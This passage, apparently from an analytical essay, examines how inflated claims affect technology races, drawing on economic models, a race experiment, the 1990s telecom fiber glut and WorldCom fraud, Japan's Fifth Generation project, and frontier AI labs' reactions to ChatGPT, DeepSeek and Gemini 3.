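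For example, suppose both firms initially think there is a 50% chance that the step is possible, and each would take two years on average to solve it if it is. If each would announce a success immediately and neither does so in the first year, their estimate should fall to 27%. After two years without an announcement, it should be 12%. A believable announcement at that point would raise it to 100%.

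Firms in the model can hide a success but not invent one. A firm that succeeds late in the race keeps quiet and hopes that its competitor will give up. A false announcement of success would instead persuade a competitor that was about to quit to keep going, so the lie would be worthwhile only if it also influenced another audience.

Claims about what is possible can also draw in new competitors. If competing for the $100 million prize costs each firm $15 million to take part, two equal firms each spend another $25 million and make a small profit. A third firm stays out because it could expect to make only $11.1 million before paying the $15 million.

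Then someone claims a breakthrough that makes everybody think the prize is worth $150 million. A third firm can now expect $16.7 million before the cost of taking part, so it joins. Each of the three spends $33.3 million. The claim has increased the apparent prize by half but doubled total spending, from $50 million to $100 million, not counting the cost of taking part. If the prize is still worth only $100 million, each firm can expect to lose $15 million.

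Many AI claims serve as both advertising and technical information. Sakana's claim about faster AI code advertised the company, but it also gave every developer reason to think that huge speed-ups were available. A competitor could have wasted months looking for them if others had not exposed the errors so quickly.

If Alder says it is ahead, Birch can often wait for a product to test, since Birch learns little from the claim about what to build. If Alder says that something previously thought impossible now works, a small, quick attempt to reproduce it may be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false.

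### How exaggeration can mislead a whole industry

A rival's managers may recognize that a claim is inflated and still spend more because of it, if their investors believe it. Kumar and Langberg (2013), in *Information manipulation and rational investment booms and busts*, show that this can happen even when investors are rational and know that managers exaggerate.

In their model, firms enter a new industry one after another. Most firms are productive in a good industry and fewer are in a poor one, but investors don't know whether the industry is good or poor. Managers know whether their own firms are productive, and they enjoy running bigger businesses, so managers of unproductive firms are tempted to claim that their firms are productive.

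Investors can pay these managers to tell the truth, but they have to pay more when a good report would bring in more money. Investors also can't credibly promise to hold money back from firms with good reports, because a new owner could buy such a firm and invest the profitable amount anyway. When honesty becomes too expensive, rational investors tolerate some exaggeration.

Each good report makes investors more optimistic about the industry. They then offer more money to the next firm that gives a good report, which makes exaggeration more tempting. In one version of the model, reports become less informative as optimism grows, until they contain no information and investors' beliefs stop changing.

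Kumar and Langberg simulated a case in which 95% of firms are productive in a good industry and 60% in a poor one. If the industry was poor, investors had a 13.4% chance of getting stuck in this optimistic state. The simulation's numbers imply that investors initially give the industry a 10% chance of being good, and that their estimate gets stuck at about 45%.

That belief is rational. Imagine 1,000 such industries, of which 100 are good. Investors become optimistic about all 100 good industries and about 121 of the 900 poor ones. They can't tell these 221 industries apart, so each has a 100 in 221, or 45%, chance of being good as far as they know. They invest too much in the 121 poor industries and too little in the 100 good ones, because exaggeration has made honest good news less convincing. If AI is like one of the good industries, overclaims could be slowing investment in it.

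Exaggeration increases in the model when capital is cheap and managers gain more from controlling large investments, both plausible conditions in a hot market. The model also assumes that investors see no results until every firm has entered. When Kumar and Langberg let investors observe earlier firms' output after a delay, investors eventually learned the truth, but they could still invest the wrong amount in the meantime. The delay is short for a chatbot that anyone can test on the day of its release, but much longer for a laboratory that plans years of research before selling anything.

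In the model, lies could cause a boom, but a boom doesn't prove that anyone lied. In *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023), rational investors can rush into an unproductive technology just because the early information about it was too optimistic. Measuring the effect of lies requires comparing companies that heard them with similar companies that didn't, as Beatty and colleagues did for accounting fraud.

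### What happened when people raced for money

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers evidence of how people behave in a race, though it did not test how they respond to false claims. Players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but riskier. The researchers recruited participants online and analyzed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

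The player who advanced furthest won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had used unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
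| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but there was practically no difference (*d* = −0.03, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals). The 10% group made unsafe choices more often than the 60% group (*d* = 0.34) and the 90% group (*d* = 0.32). However, the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

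The strongest pattern was players copying their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 83% when the player had just chosen safe development and the race was at its average position. This would raise a 50% chance to 65%. In a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the increase was only about 33% and could more easily have been due to chance (*p* = .057).

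The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely significant (*p* = .048), and not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves (*p* = .113). After players had made an unsafe move themselves, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. Simpler analyses that estimated one overall effect of race position also associated being ahead with more unsafe choices.

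Even a firm result about falling behind would not contradict the contest between Alder and Birch. A company that thinks it has little chance of winning may cut its total spending and still take more risks with the money it does spend, since skipping a safety test saves time and money. The experiment could not show this combination because players chose how to develop their technology but not how much to spend on it.

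Unlike these players, a frontier developer has boards, safety staff, regulators and customers who may object to a dangerous shortcut, and it has far more than £2 at stake. It may also face several competitors at once. In the experiment, only the person who took a risk could suffer from it, whereas an unsafe AI system can harm people who had no say in the decision. That could make companies more reckless than the players, because others would bear part of the harm, or more careful, because they could face lawsuits and public anger.

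The most important difference for overclaims is that players in the experiment saw each other's real moves, so nobody could bluff. The tendency to copy an opponent probably applies to companies better than the exact percentages do, since it also appears in many other experiments where people play the same game repeatedly. But a company that would react to a competitor's actual shortcut might ignore an unproven boast.

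A small change to the experiment would test this directly. Players could see only what their opponent reported about the race, and in some groups the opponent could lie. If players took as many risks after false reports of a lead as after true ones, overclaims could make a race less safe without anyone actually getting ahead. If they ignored reports they couldn't check, neither bluffs nor honest warnings that a competitor was ahead would have much effect.

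## What did inflated claims do in earlier technology booms?

Unlike the players in the race experiment, American telecommunications companies in the late 1990s could not see what their rivals were really doing. They planned their networks around a claim that internet traffic doubled every three months, or every 100 days in some versions, and buried millions of miles of fiber-optic cable to carry the expected traffic. The claim was false for most of the boom. Engineers later reconstructed the true figures, so the claim can be compared with actual traffic growth.

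### A factor of 17 million

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, was among the first to question the claim. He pointed out in *Internet growth* that traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. Traffic that doubles once a year grows only 64-fold in six years.

Simple arithmetic was enough to show that American internet traffic could not have grown 16 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. The country's main long-distance links carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. That much growth would have produced enough traffic to send each of 500 million internet users 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

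The claim had once been true. Traffic grew roughly 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Because of that burst, traffic grew well over 1,000-fold in the six years to the end of 2000, rather than the 64-fold that doubling every year would have produced. But from 1997 it roughly doubled each year, Odlyzko estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. The table compares these estimates with the growth the claim would have implied from the end of 1996.

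| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 24,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 384,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 6.1 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 98 million |

By the end of 2000, anyone who had relied on the claim for four years would have overestimated traffic by a factor of about 3,000 to 5,000.

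### How one company's capacity became everyone's traffic

The claim that network traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi attributed the estimate to UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, citing the Inktomi paper, according to *off-topic*, a message Odlyzko sent to a mailing list for network engineers in 2010. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Dreazen found in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that WorldCom was also the only source for the telecommunications regulator's version.

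UUNet's managers were mostly talking about capacity, meaning how much data their own network could carry. In 1998, UUNet's John Sidgmore said fairly explicitly that the company was gaining market share and that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. Odlyzko wrote that when the engineer Bob Lucky asked about traffic at the same event, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the misunderstanding. The public then applied one fast-growing company's figure to the entire internet.

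Even the capacity figure was too high. O'Dell said in May 2000 that UUNet's network grew tenfold each year, but the accompanying slides showed sevenfold growth, which means doubling about every 130 days.

WorldCom denied that it had meant to mislead anyone. One of its senior vice presidents, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, told Dreazen that the figure honestly described the demand UUNet was seeing from internet service providers. But UUNet's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" over the previous five years. Cerf's defense does not cover that claim, which was about usage rather than capacity.

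Other people had their own reasons to repeat the claim. James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of American fiber could not meet demand over the next few years. Investors who believed him had good reason to buy Level 3's shares. Odlyzko noted in *Internet traffic growth* that *Business Week* also printed the claim in October 2000.

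### Why the people who knew better kept quiet

By the late 1990s, many experienced engineers at large networks were convinced that the claim was false, but they did not say so publicly. They could see how much traffic their networks exchanged with UUNet, and they heard from salespeople and equipment suppliers. Years later, Odlyzko asked them about the claim and summarized their answers in a message that Young (2010) reproduces in *off-topic*. Some felt it would be disloyal to criticize one of their own in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, a smaller network company, worried that publishing a lower growth rate would make people think the company was losing customers.

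AT&T's internet service told customers that traffic was growing tenfold each year. Some customers had seen Odlyzko's research and asked why its figures differed, so the service's managers called him to a meeting at the end of 2000. Odlyzko persuaded them that total internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was rapidly gaining market share. Many at the meeting seemed disappointed. The belief that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get more money from the rest of the company.

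AT&T's staff competed with other departments for money, and a frightening story about rivals helped them win it. An AI researcher who wants more chips has the same motive to take a competitor's boast seriously. Models of races usually leave out this motive because they treat each company as a single decision-maker that wants to know the truth about its rivals.

Separately, WorldCom committed accounting fraud, overstating its earnings by about $9 billion from 1999 to early 2002. About $3.9 billion of that came from treating everyday network costs as investments in 2001 and early 2002. Beatty and colleagues quote AT&T's former vice chairman, Charles Noski, as saying "we would scratch our heads" over how WorldCom achieved the results it reported. He also described discussions about spending $2 billion to $4 billion to upgrade AT&T's systems.

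*Corporate investments* (Durnev and Mangen, 2008) reports that AT&T's former chief executive, Michael Armstrong, later blamed WorldCom's fraud for the decision to sell AT&T's cable business. So a false report of a rival's success may have pushed AT&T both to spend more and to sell part of its business. Both executives spoke after WorldCom's collapse, when the fraud was a convenient explanation for their own decisions.

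### How much unused fiber did the claim create?

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fiber in the United States fivefold. Better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only fourfold.

Demand grew so little partly because internet traffic started as a small share of it. Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997 show what happens if each type of traffic grows at a constant rate for four years, with the starting total set to 100.

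| Type of traffic | End of 1997 | Yearly growth | End of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data links | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The networks made sense to people who believed the claim that the internet was growing 16-fold every year. At that rate, total demand would have grown about 6,500-fold, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small.

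Companies were using only 2.7% of installed fiber when Dreazen wrote, and the price of capacity had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported a similar figure, 5%. These percentages overstate the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than adding a few extra strands of fiber to the cable, so a sensible company buries more than it needs.

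The glut had causes other than the false claim. Between 1997 and 2001, the amount of fiber grew fivefold and demand grew fourfold, so supply would have roughly matched demand if each strand had not also come to carry more data. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom and bust can be understood only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasting much harder. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* found that companies had not built too many physical networks. It found excessive expansion only when it counted shared routes, which could appear on several companies' maps because companies had swapped and leased so much capacity.

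The claim also seems to have led investors to put money into the wrong part of the network. Deseret News reported a glut of long-distance lines alongside a shortage of fast local connections to homes and offices. Odlyzko argued that the claim misdirected engineering as well, because people who expected a permanent shortage of capacity worked on complicated ways to ration it. In his view, users mainly wanted quick responses, which simple, lightly used links could provide.

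### Did the rivals of fraudulent companies invest more?

Beatty and colleagues tested whether the WorldCom story was typical. They identified 35 companies, each in a different industry, that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2009. All had been in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, so their rivals would have paid attention to their results. The researchers then studied 2,305 "peers", their term for other firms in the same narrow industries.

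They compared the peers with firms in the same broad industry but a different narrow one. For a telephone company, the peers would be other telephone companies, and the comparison group might include broadcasters. If a boom were the only cause, investment should have risen in both groups.

Investment rose only among the peers. Their annual investment averaged 40.0% of the value of their existing buildings and equipment in the three years before the frauds, and 44.9% during the frauds. In the comparison group, it fell from 34.3% to 31.9%, so the gap between the two groups widened by 7.3 percentage points. After adjusting for differences such as size, debt, sales growth and the fraudulent company's own investment, the researchers estimated the effect at 5.4 points.

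They describe an effect of this size as an increase of about 20%, but they divide it by a baseline from their statistical model that is lower than the peers' actual average of 40.0%. Compared with that average, the increase is about 14%, which is still large.

A boom might tempt companies to commit fraud, so the researchers also checked the timing.

| Period | Peers' extra investment (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
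|---|---|---|
| Year before the fraud began | −2.9 | No |
| Year it began | +1.0 | No |
| First year after that | +5.4 | Yes |
| Second year after that | +6.0 | Yes |
| Year after the fraud ended | −1.4 | No |

Peers invested more only after the false reports began to appear, and the extra investment stopped when the fraud ended. The effect was about the same in fast-growing and slow-growing industries. Both results are evidence against the idea that booms caused both the fraud and the investment. They do not fully rule it out, because peers' share prices also rose much more than the comparison group's during the frauds. Either the false reports or real good news about those industries could have caused that rise.

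As another check, the researchers compared divisions of the same company. For instance, a peer that made both telephones and televisions could have responded to a telephone maker's fraud in only one of those divisions. The estimated effect was similar, at 5.7 points, but the evidence for it was weaker.

Peers invested 8.8 points more when the overstatement was in the largest third than when it was in the smallest third. The effect on peers was also larger in industries with optimistic investors, cheap capital and many acquisitions, as Kumar and Langberg's model of rational booms predicts.

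Peers responded only when the fraud involved inflated revenue, which was true of 14 of the 35 companies. Invented sales suggest that customers want more of the product, while hidden costs make the company look efficient. A rival deciding whether to expand cares much more about demand than about another company's efficiency. Because peers responded only to revenue fraud, the main result depends on only 14 industries.

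Stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, may have helped spread the false information. The effect appeared only in industries where the fraudulent company and its peers shared more analysts than their similarity would explain. Analysts there also recommended the peers' shares more strongly during the fraud. Analysts who believe a false report might pressure a rival's managers to expand even if those managers doubt it.

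Some managers at peer companies seem to have believed the false good news. During the frauds, executives and other insiders at these companies bought more of their own company's shares, relative to how many they sold, than insiders in the comparison group did, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had thought the news was fake.

The extra investment seems to have earned less than usual, but there's little reason to think it was worthless. Normally, peers that invested more had higher cash flow three years later. This relationship was about 40% weaker for investments made during the frauds. But part of the contrast the researchers emphasize comes from the comparison group, whose investments became more profitable over the same period.

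### Are these effects as large as they look?

Later research extended the finding to ordinary companies. *Do False Financial Statements Distort Peer Firms' Decisions?* (Li, 2016) used a larger sample of accounting cases and found that peers also changed their research spending, advertising and prices. Large peers and those with more capable managers were less affected. The distortion was greater when more people followed the company that had misreported and when several companies in the industry had misreported. If this applies to AI, a false claim from a famous laboratory would do more harm than one from an obscure startup, but the laboratory's biggest rivals would be less affected.

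If false good news makes rivals expand, they should cut back when it is corrected. Durnev and Mangen studied the competitors of 713 companies that corrected their published accounts between 1997 and 2002. Compared with similar firms, these competitors invested between 3% and 16% less in each of the three years after the announcement. When the announcement lowered a competitor's share price by an additional 2.5%, its cut in investment was about 6% larger, relative to the average.

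Many of those corrections concerned honest errors, so the study does not isolate the effect of lies. Competitors may also have cut back because investors grew suspicious of the whole industry and made it harder to raise money. Durnev and Mangen adjusted for this as well as they could.

The most recent study suggests that companies respond more to their rivals' investment than to what those rivals say. *Decomposing the Spillover Effects of Financial Restatements on Corporate Investment* (Ditzen, Grieser and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which a company's accounts could affect its competitors. Competitors might read the accounts and change their plans, or they might react to other companies' investment and prompt further reactions. The study found that the direct effect of the information was modest at most, and that nearly all the spillover came from companies responding to each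 other's investment. Its estimates differ considerably from earlier ones.

How a false AI claim would affect competitors depends on whether they react mainly to claims or to spending. If they reacted mainly to claims, a false one would quickly stop affecting them once it was exposed. If they react mainly to spending, a company could use a false claim to raise money, spend it on chips and alarm competitors that had never believed the claim. The company would still have the chips after the claim was corrected.

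All these studies concern false accounts, not false claims about technology. Rivals have more reason to trust a listed company's accounts than a demonstration video, because auditors check the accounts. False accounts can also go uncorrected for years, while outsiders can quickly test a released product. A typical inflated AI claim therefore probably has smaller and briefer effects than false accounts do. An inflated claim about a model that outsiders can't test is more like false accounts.

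### Japan's Fifth Generation project

One famous race in AI began in October 1981, when Japanese officials and researchers at a conference in Tokyo announced a ten-year government project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The previous four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips with very large numbers of components. The new machines were meant to reason logically, draw on large stores of knowledge, and understand speech and ordinary language.

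The project measured speed in logical inferences per second. If a computer is given the facts that all importers need a license and that Tanaka is an importer, it makes one inference when it concludes that Tanaka needs a license. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences per second. The Japanese wanted to reach 100 million to 1 billion by running many processors at once.

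The announcement was a forecast rather than a capability overclaim, since nobody said that Japan already had such a machine. But Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, which made the plan seem believable. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

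Other countries responded before the project had produced much. American companies formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and in 1984 Congress relaxed competition law to make such partnerships easier. The British government and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started their own programs.

| Program | Approximate cost | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
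| Fifth Generation, Japan, from 1982 | $400 million | Experimental parallel computers and software, but no successful commercial product |
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Advances in parallel computing and computer vision, but not the machine intelligence it sought |
| Alvey, Britain, 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Closer cooperation between universities and companies, but no lasting recovery of the British computer industry |

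The American and British programs together cost more than three times as much as the Japanese one. Japan's announcement was only part of the reason for that spending. DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s, and its managers already wanted to do more. Like AT&T's engineers, they found that a frightening competitor helped them get money.

Japan's largest prototypes reached roughly the lower end of the speed target, but they could not hold a conversation or translate freely. They also depended on specialized hardware, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy it. In 1992, the Japanese government offered to give the software away.

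Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the American program, describes a similar failure. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. These projects fell short, and the agency cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. But its money had also supported Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, which a small neural network learned to steer in 1989. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people, later became the basis of modern AI.

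The announcement therefore helped speed up AI spending in three countries, but much of the money went into specialized machines and hand-written rules that turned out to be dead ends. Those who copy a rival's goals may also copy its mistakes. With only one case, nobody can know what researchers would otherwise have done with the money.

### Do hot markets fund bad startups or bold ones?

Investors in a hot market may become careless, but they may also become willing to try riskier ideas. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). They studied what became of American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004.

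Startups that first raised money in hot markets were more likely to fail, but those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading than similar companies first funded in quieter periods. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. These bigger successes suggest that investors did more than lower their standards. The same pattern appeared among the most experienced venture firms, so inexperienced investors were not the only cause.

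Good ideas can attract money, which would produce the same pattern. To isolate the effect of money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used changes in fundraising by buyout funds, as Dyck and colleagues later did in their study of fraud. Their results suggested that abundant money itself led investors to back more unusual startups.

For example, suppose an investor can spend $5 million to test an idea that has a 10% chance of working. If it works and other investors pay for the next stage, the first investor's shares will be worth $60 million. Without more money, the startup will close even if the test succeeds. The investment is worth $3 million on average in a quiet market, where the chance of finding that money is 50%, so the investor should refuse. In a hot market, where the chance is 90%, it is worth $5.4 million, so the investor should accept.

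The idea is equally good in both markets, so a higher failure rate does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The results are limited, though, because patents measure inventions rather than benefits to society, and companies that reach the stock market are an unusual group. If investors were more selective about which hot-market startups to list, those that listed would look better for that reason alone.

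Dyck and colleagues found that startups funded in hot markets also committed more detected fraud. This is compatible with Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's findings, because investors who fund strange ideas quickly give a chance both to founders whose ideas work and to founders who are lying. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's findings support the case for cheap capital, but they provide no evidence that innovation needs false claims.

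### What bubbles leave behind

Investors who lose money in a bubble sometimes pay for things that everyone else can use for decades. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is a common example. Railways built in that period carried passengers and freight long after their investors had lost their money. Some of the boom's forecasts were still no better than UUNet's. Odlyzko quotes an account of a "traffic taker", a man hired to estimate how much business a proposed railway would get. He counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed there would be as many every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the figure to allow for growth. He concluded that sheep alone would earn the railway a 15% return.

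PBS's *Boom and Bust* compared the fiber boom with America's nineteenth-century railroads. Fiber stays in the ground when its owner goes bankrupt, and a new owner that bought it cheaply can charge low prices. Odlyzko noted that total revenue from telecommunications services kept rising during the crash, while equipment suppliers suffered most. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) says that the internet's rapid growth, and the belief that it was growing even faster, led to a surge in research and development as well as construction. Some of the 100-fold improvement in each strand's capacity may therefore have depended on that false belief.

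In *The Great Telecom Implosion*, Starr (2002) counted half a million lost jobs, 23 bankruptcies and a fall of about $2 trillion in the value of telecommunications companies, though much of that value had existed only on paper. The telecom crash also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. Dreazen reported that a new fiber company would find it almost impossible to raise money, however good its technology.

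How much a bubble leaves behind also depends on what people bought. A fiber cable can last for decades, but the equipment at each end becomes outdated much sooner. AI companies spend heavily on chips, which age more like the equipment than the cable. Their buildings, power connections and published research may last, but a company's unpublished discoveries can be lost if it fails.

Odlyzko granted that the traffic claim had probably done some good by convincing people that the internet was unlike the old telephone network and needed new planning methods. But internet traffic really was doubling every year while phone traffic grew by only about 10%, and that difference should have been enough to convince them.

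## Are inflated claims speeding up or misdirecting frontier AI now?

Telecom companies took years to learn how much traffic their rivals really carried, but AI developers can test a competitor's new model the day it comes out. They have still reacted to one another with emergency memos, reorganized teams and perhaps earlier release dates. In the five cases below, no developer is known to have reacted to a claim that later proved false, although many people badly misread a true claim about DeepSeek.

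### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anyone could try it, so Google could test what the chatbot could do without relying on OpenAI's claims. Google's managers declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because people might ask a chatbot questions instead of searching the web.

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Depending on what Pichai meant, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by several months or hardly at all.

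Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that in 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Sergey Brin returned to full-time work. The following year, Google's image generator produced absurd historical pictures and its search summaries recommended glue as a pizza topping. Haste may have contributed to those mistakes, but we can't tell from the public record how much testing Google would otherwise have done.

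### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its language model V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. heise online's *DeepSeek* notes that the company used 2,048 Nvidia chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days.

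The figure covered only the official training of that one model. DeepSeek said in the same document that the figure excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists other costs that critics found missing, including salaries, data and failed training runs.

The figure also excludes the price of buying chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the relevant generation, worth about $1 billion. At that price, about $20,000 per chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million.

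Many readers took the $5.6 million to be the cost of developing the model, or even of competing with American AI companies. Bizcommunity's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* compared "roughly $6m" with the $80 billion Microsoft had earmarked for AI in one fiscal year and the $65 billion Meta had pledged. Those budgets paid for data centers that would train many models and serve customers for years, so the size of DeepSeek's advantage depends almost entirely on which costs are compared.

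| What DeepSeek's figure is compared with | American figure | Multiple of DeepSeek's | Is it the same kind of cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million hours | 11 | Yes |
| Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "A few $10M's"; $30 million assumed here | 5 | Roughly |
| Training GPT-4 | More than $100 million | At least 18 | Unclear |
| Meta's planned AI spending for 2025 | Up to $65 billion | 11,700 | No |

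Willison made the first comparison soon after V3 came out. The Claude figure comes from Amodei and the GPT-4 figure from OpenAI's Sam Altman. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that Altman did not explain what his figure included. Renting 30,000 chips at $3 an hour each for 50 days would cost $108 million, so he might have meant the final training run alone, or included all the experiments before it.

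Amodei also argued that a large saving was normal. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. American models of similar ability were about a year old, and he judged V3 to be enough worse than them to halve the training cost. Together, these two factors would make V3 eight times cheaper to train without any unusual breakthrough. Amodei had a stake in playing down a competitor, and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But he accepted DeepSeek's figure for argument's sake and called some of its engineering innovative. He also cautioned that outsiders could not verify how much text DeepSeek had trained on, which affects the cost.

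As far as anyone has shown, the number was accurate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called it "misleading" because of what it left out. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the error mainly to the public reaction, which is fairer because DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself. Once people repeated the number without those exclusions, it worked like an inflated capability claim, making DeepSeek seem able to build frontier AI for almost nothing.

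### Investors and rivals drew opposite conclusions

The stock market did not react to the number for a month. Then DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that could reason through problems in steps, and the company's free app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, erasing $593 billion of its market value, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. It was the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history. One economist said that cheap models could mean less demand for chips, power and data centers.

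The misunderstanding would have slowed the race if AI companies had shared it, but Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans. Meta announced its plan to invest $60 billion to $65 billion days before the crash and repeated it afterward, according to MarketBeat (2025). DeepSeek therefore can't explain the size of that budget. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would increase demand.

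Amodei gave a similar reason for expecting developers to spend more on training. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model that can do 60% of important coding tasks, and a new method halves that cost. If a better model is worth far more, a developer will spend the full $100 million instead of saving $50 million, and will get a model that can do more than 60% of those tasks.

OpenAI's response is harder to interpret. Altman praised R1 on January 28 and promised that "we will pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini three days later, but this matched a schedule Altman had given before R1 came out. On January 17, exactly two weeks before the release, he had said that o3-mini was about "a couple of weeks" away, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*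 OpenAI may have brought forward other products for which it had given no date, such as the research agent it launched a few days after o3-mini.

OpenAI declared an emergency over DeepSeek, Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*. According to Pastor, Altman conceded that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open-source AI. These reactions would make sense even if OpenAI had read the cost figure correctly, because R1 was a strong model that anyone could download.

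### OpenAI after Gemini 3

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, its *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* claimed first place on a popular leaderboard and "PhD-level reasoning". The second claim is too vague to test, but independent evaluators confirmed that the model was ahead. The Decoder reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and put it first on five of ten core benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* also ranked it first of the 147 models that the research group was tracking at the time. A year later it ranked 55th of 240.

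On December 1, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and AI agents. Kahn and colleagues reported that the emergency would last eight weeks. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11.

TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* reports, citing The Verge, that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the company had rushed and said it had worked on the model for many months. Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that customers had already tested it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the "code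 red" memo.

Both accounts can be true. A company can't build a frontier model in ten days, but it can shorten the final round of improvements by a week or two. If the reports are right, OpenAI cut about that much time from GPT-5.2's development in response to Gemini 3. Nobody has published a record of which tests, if any, OpenAI shortened.

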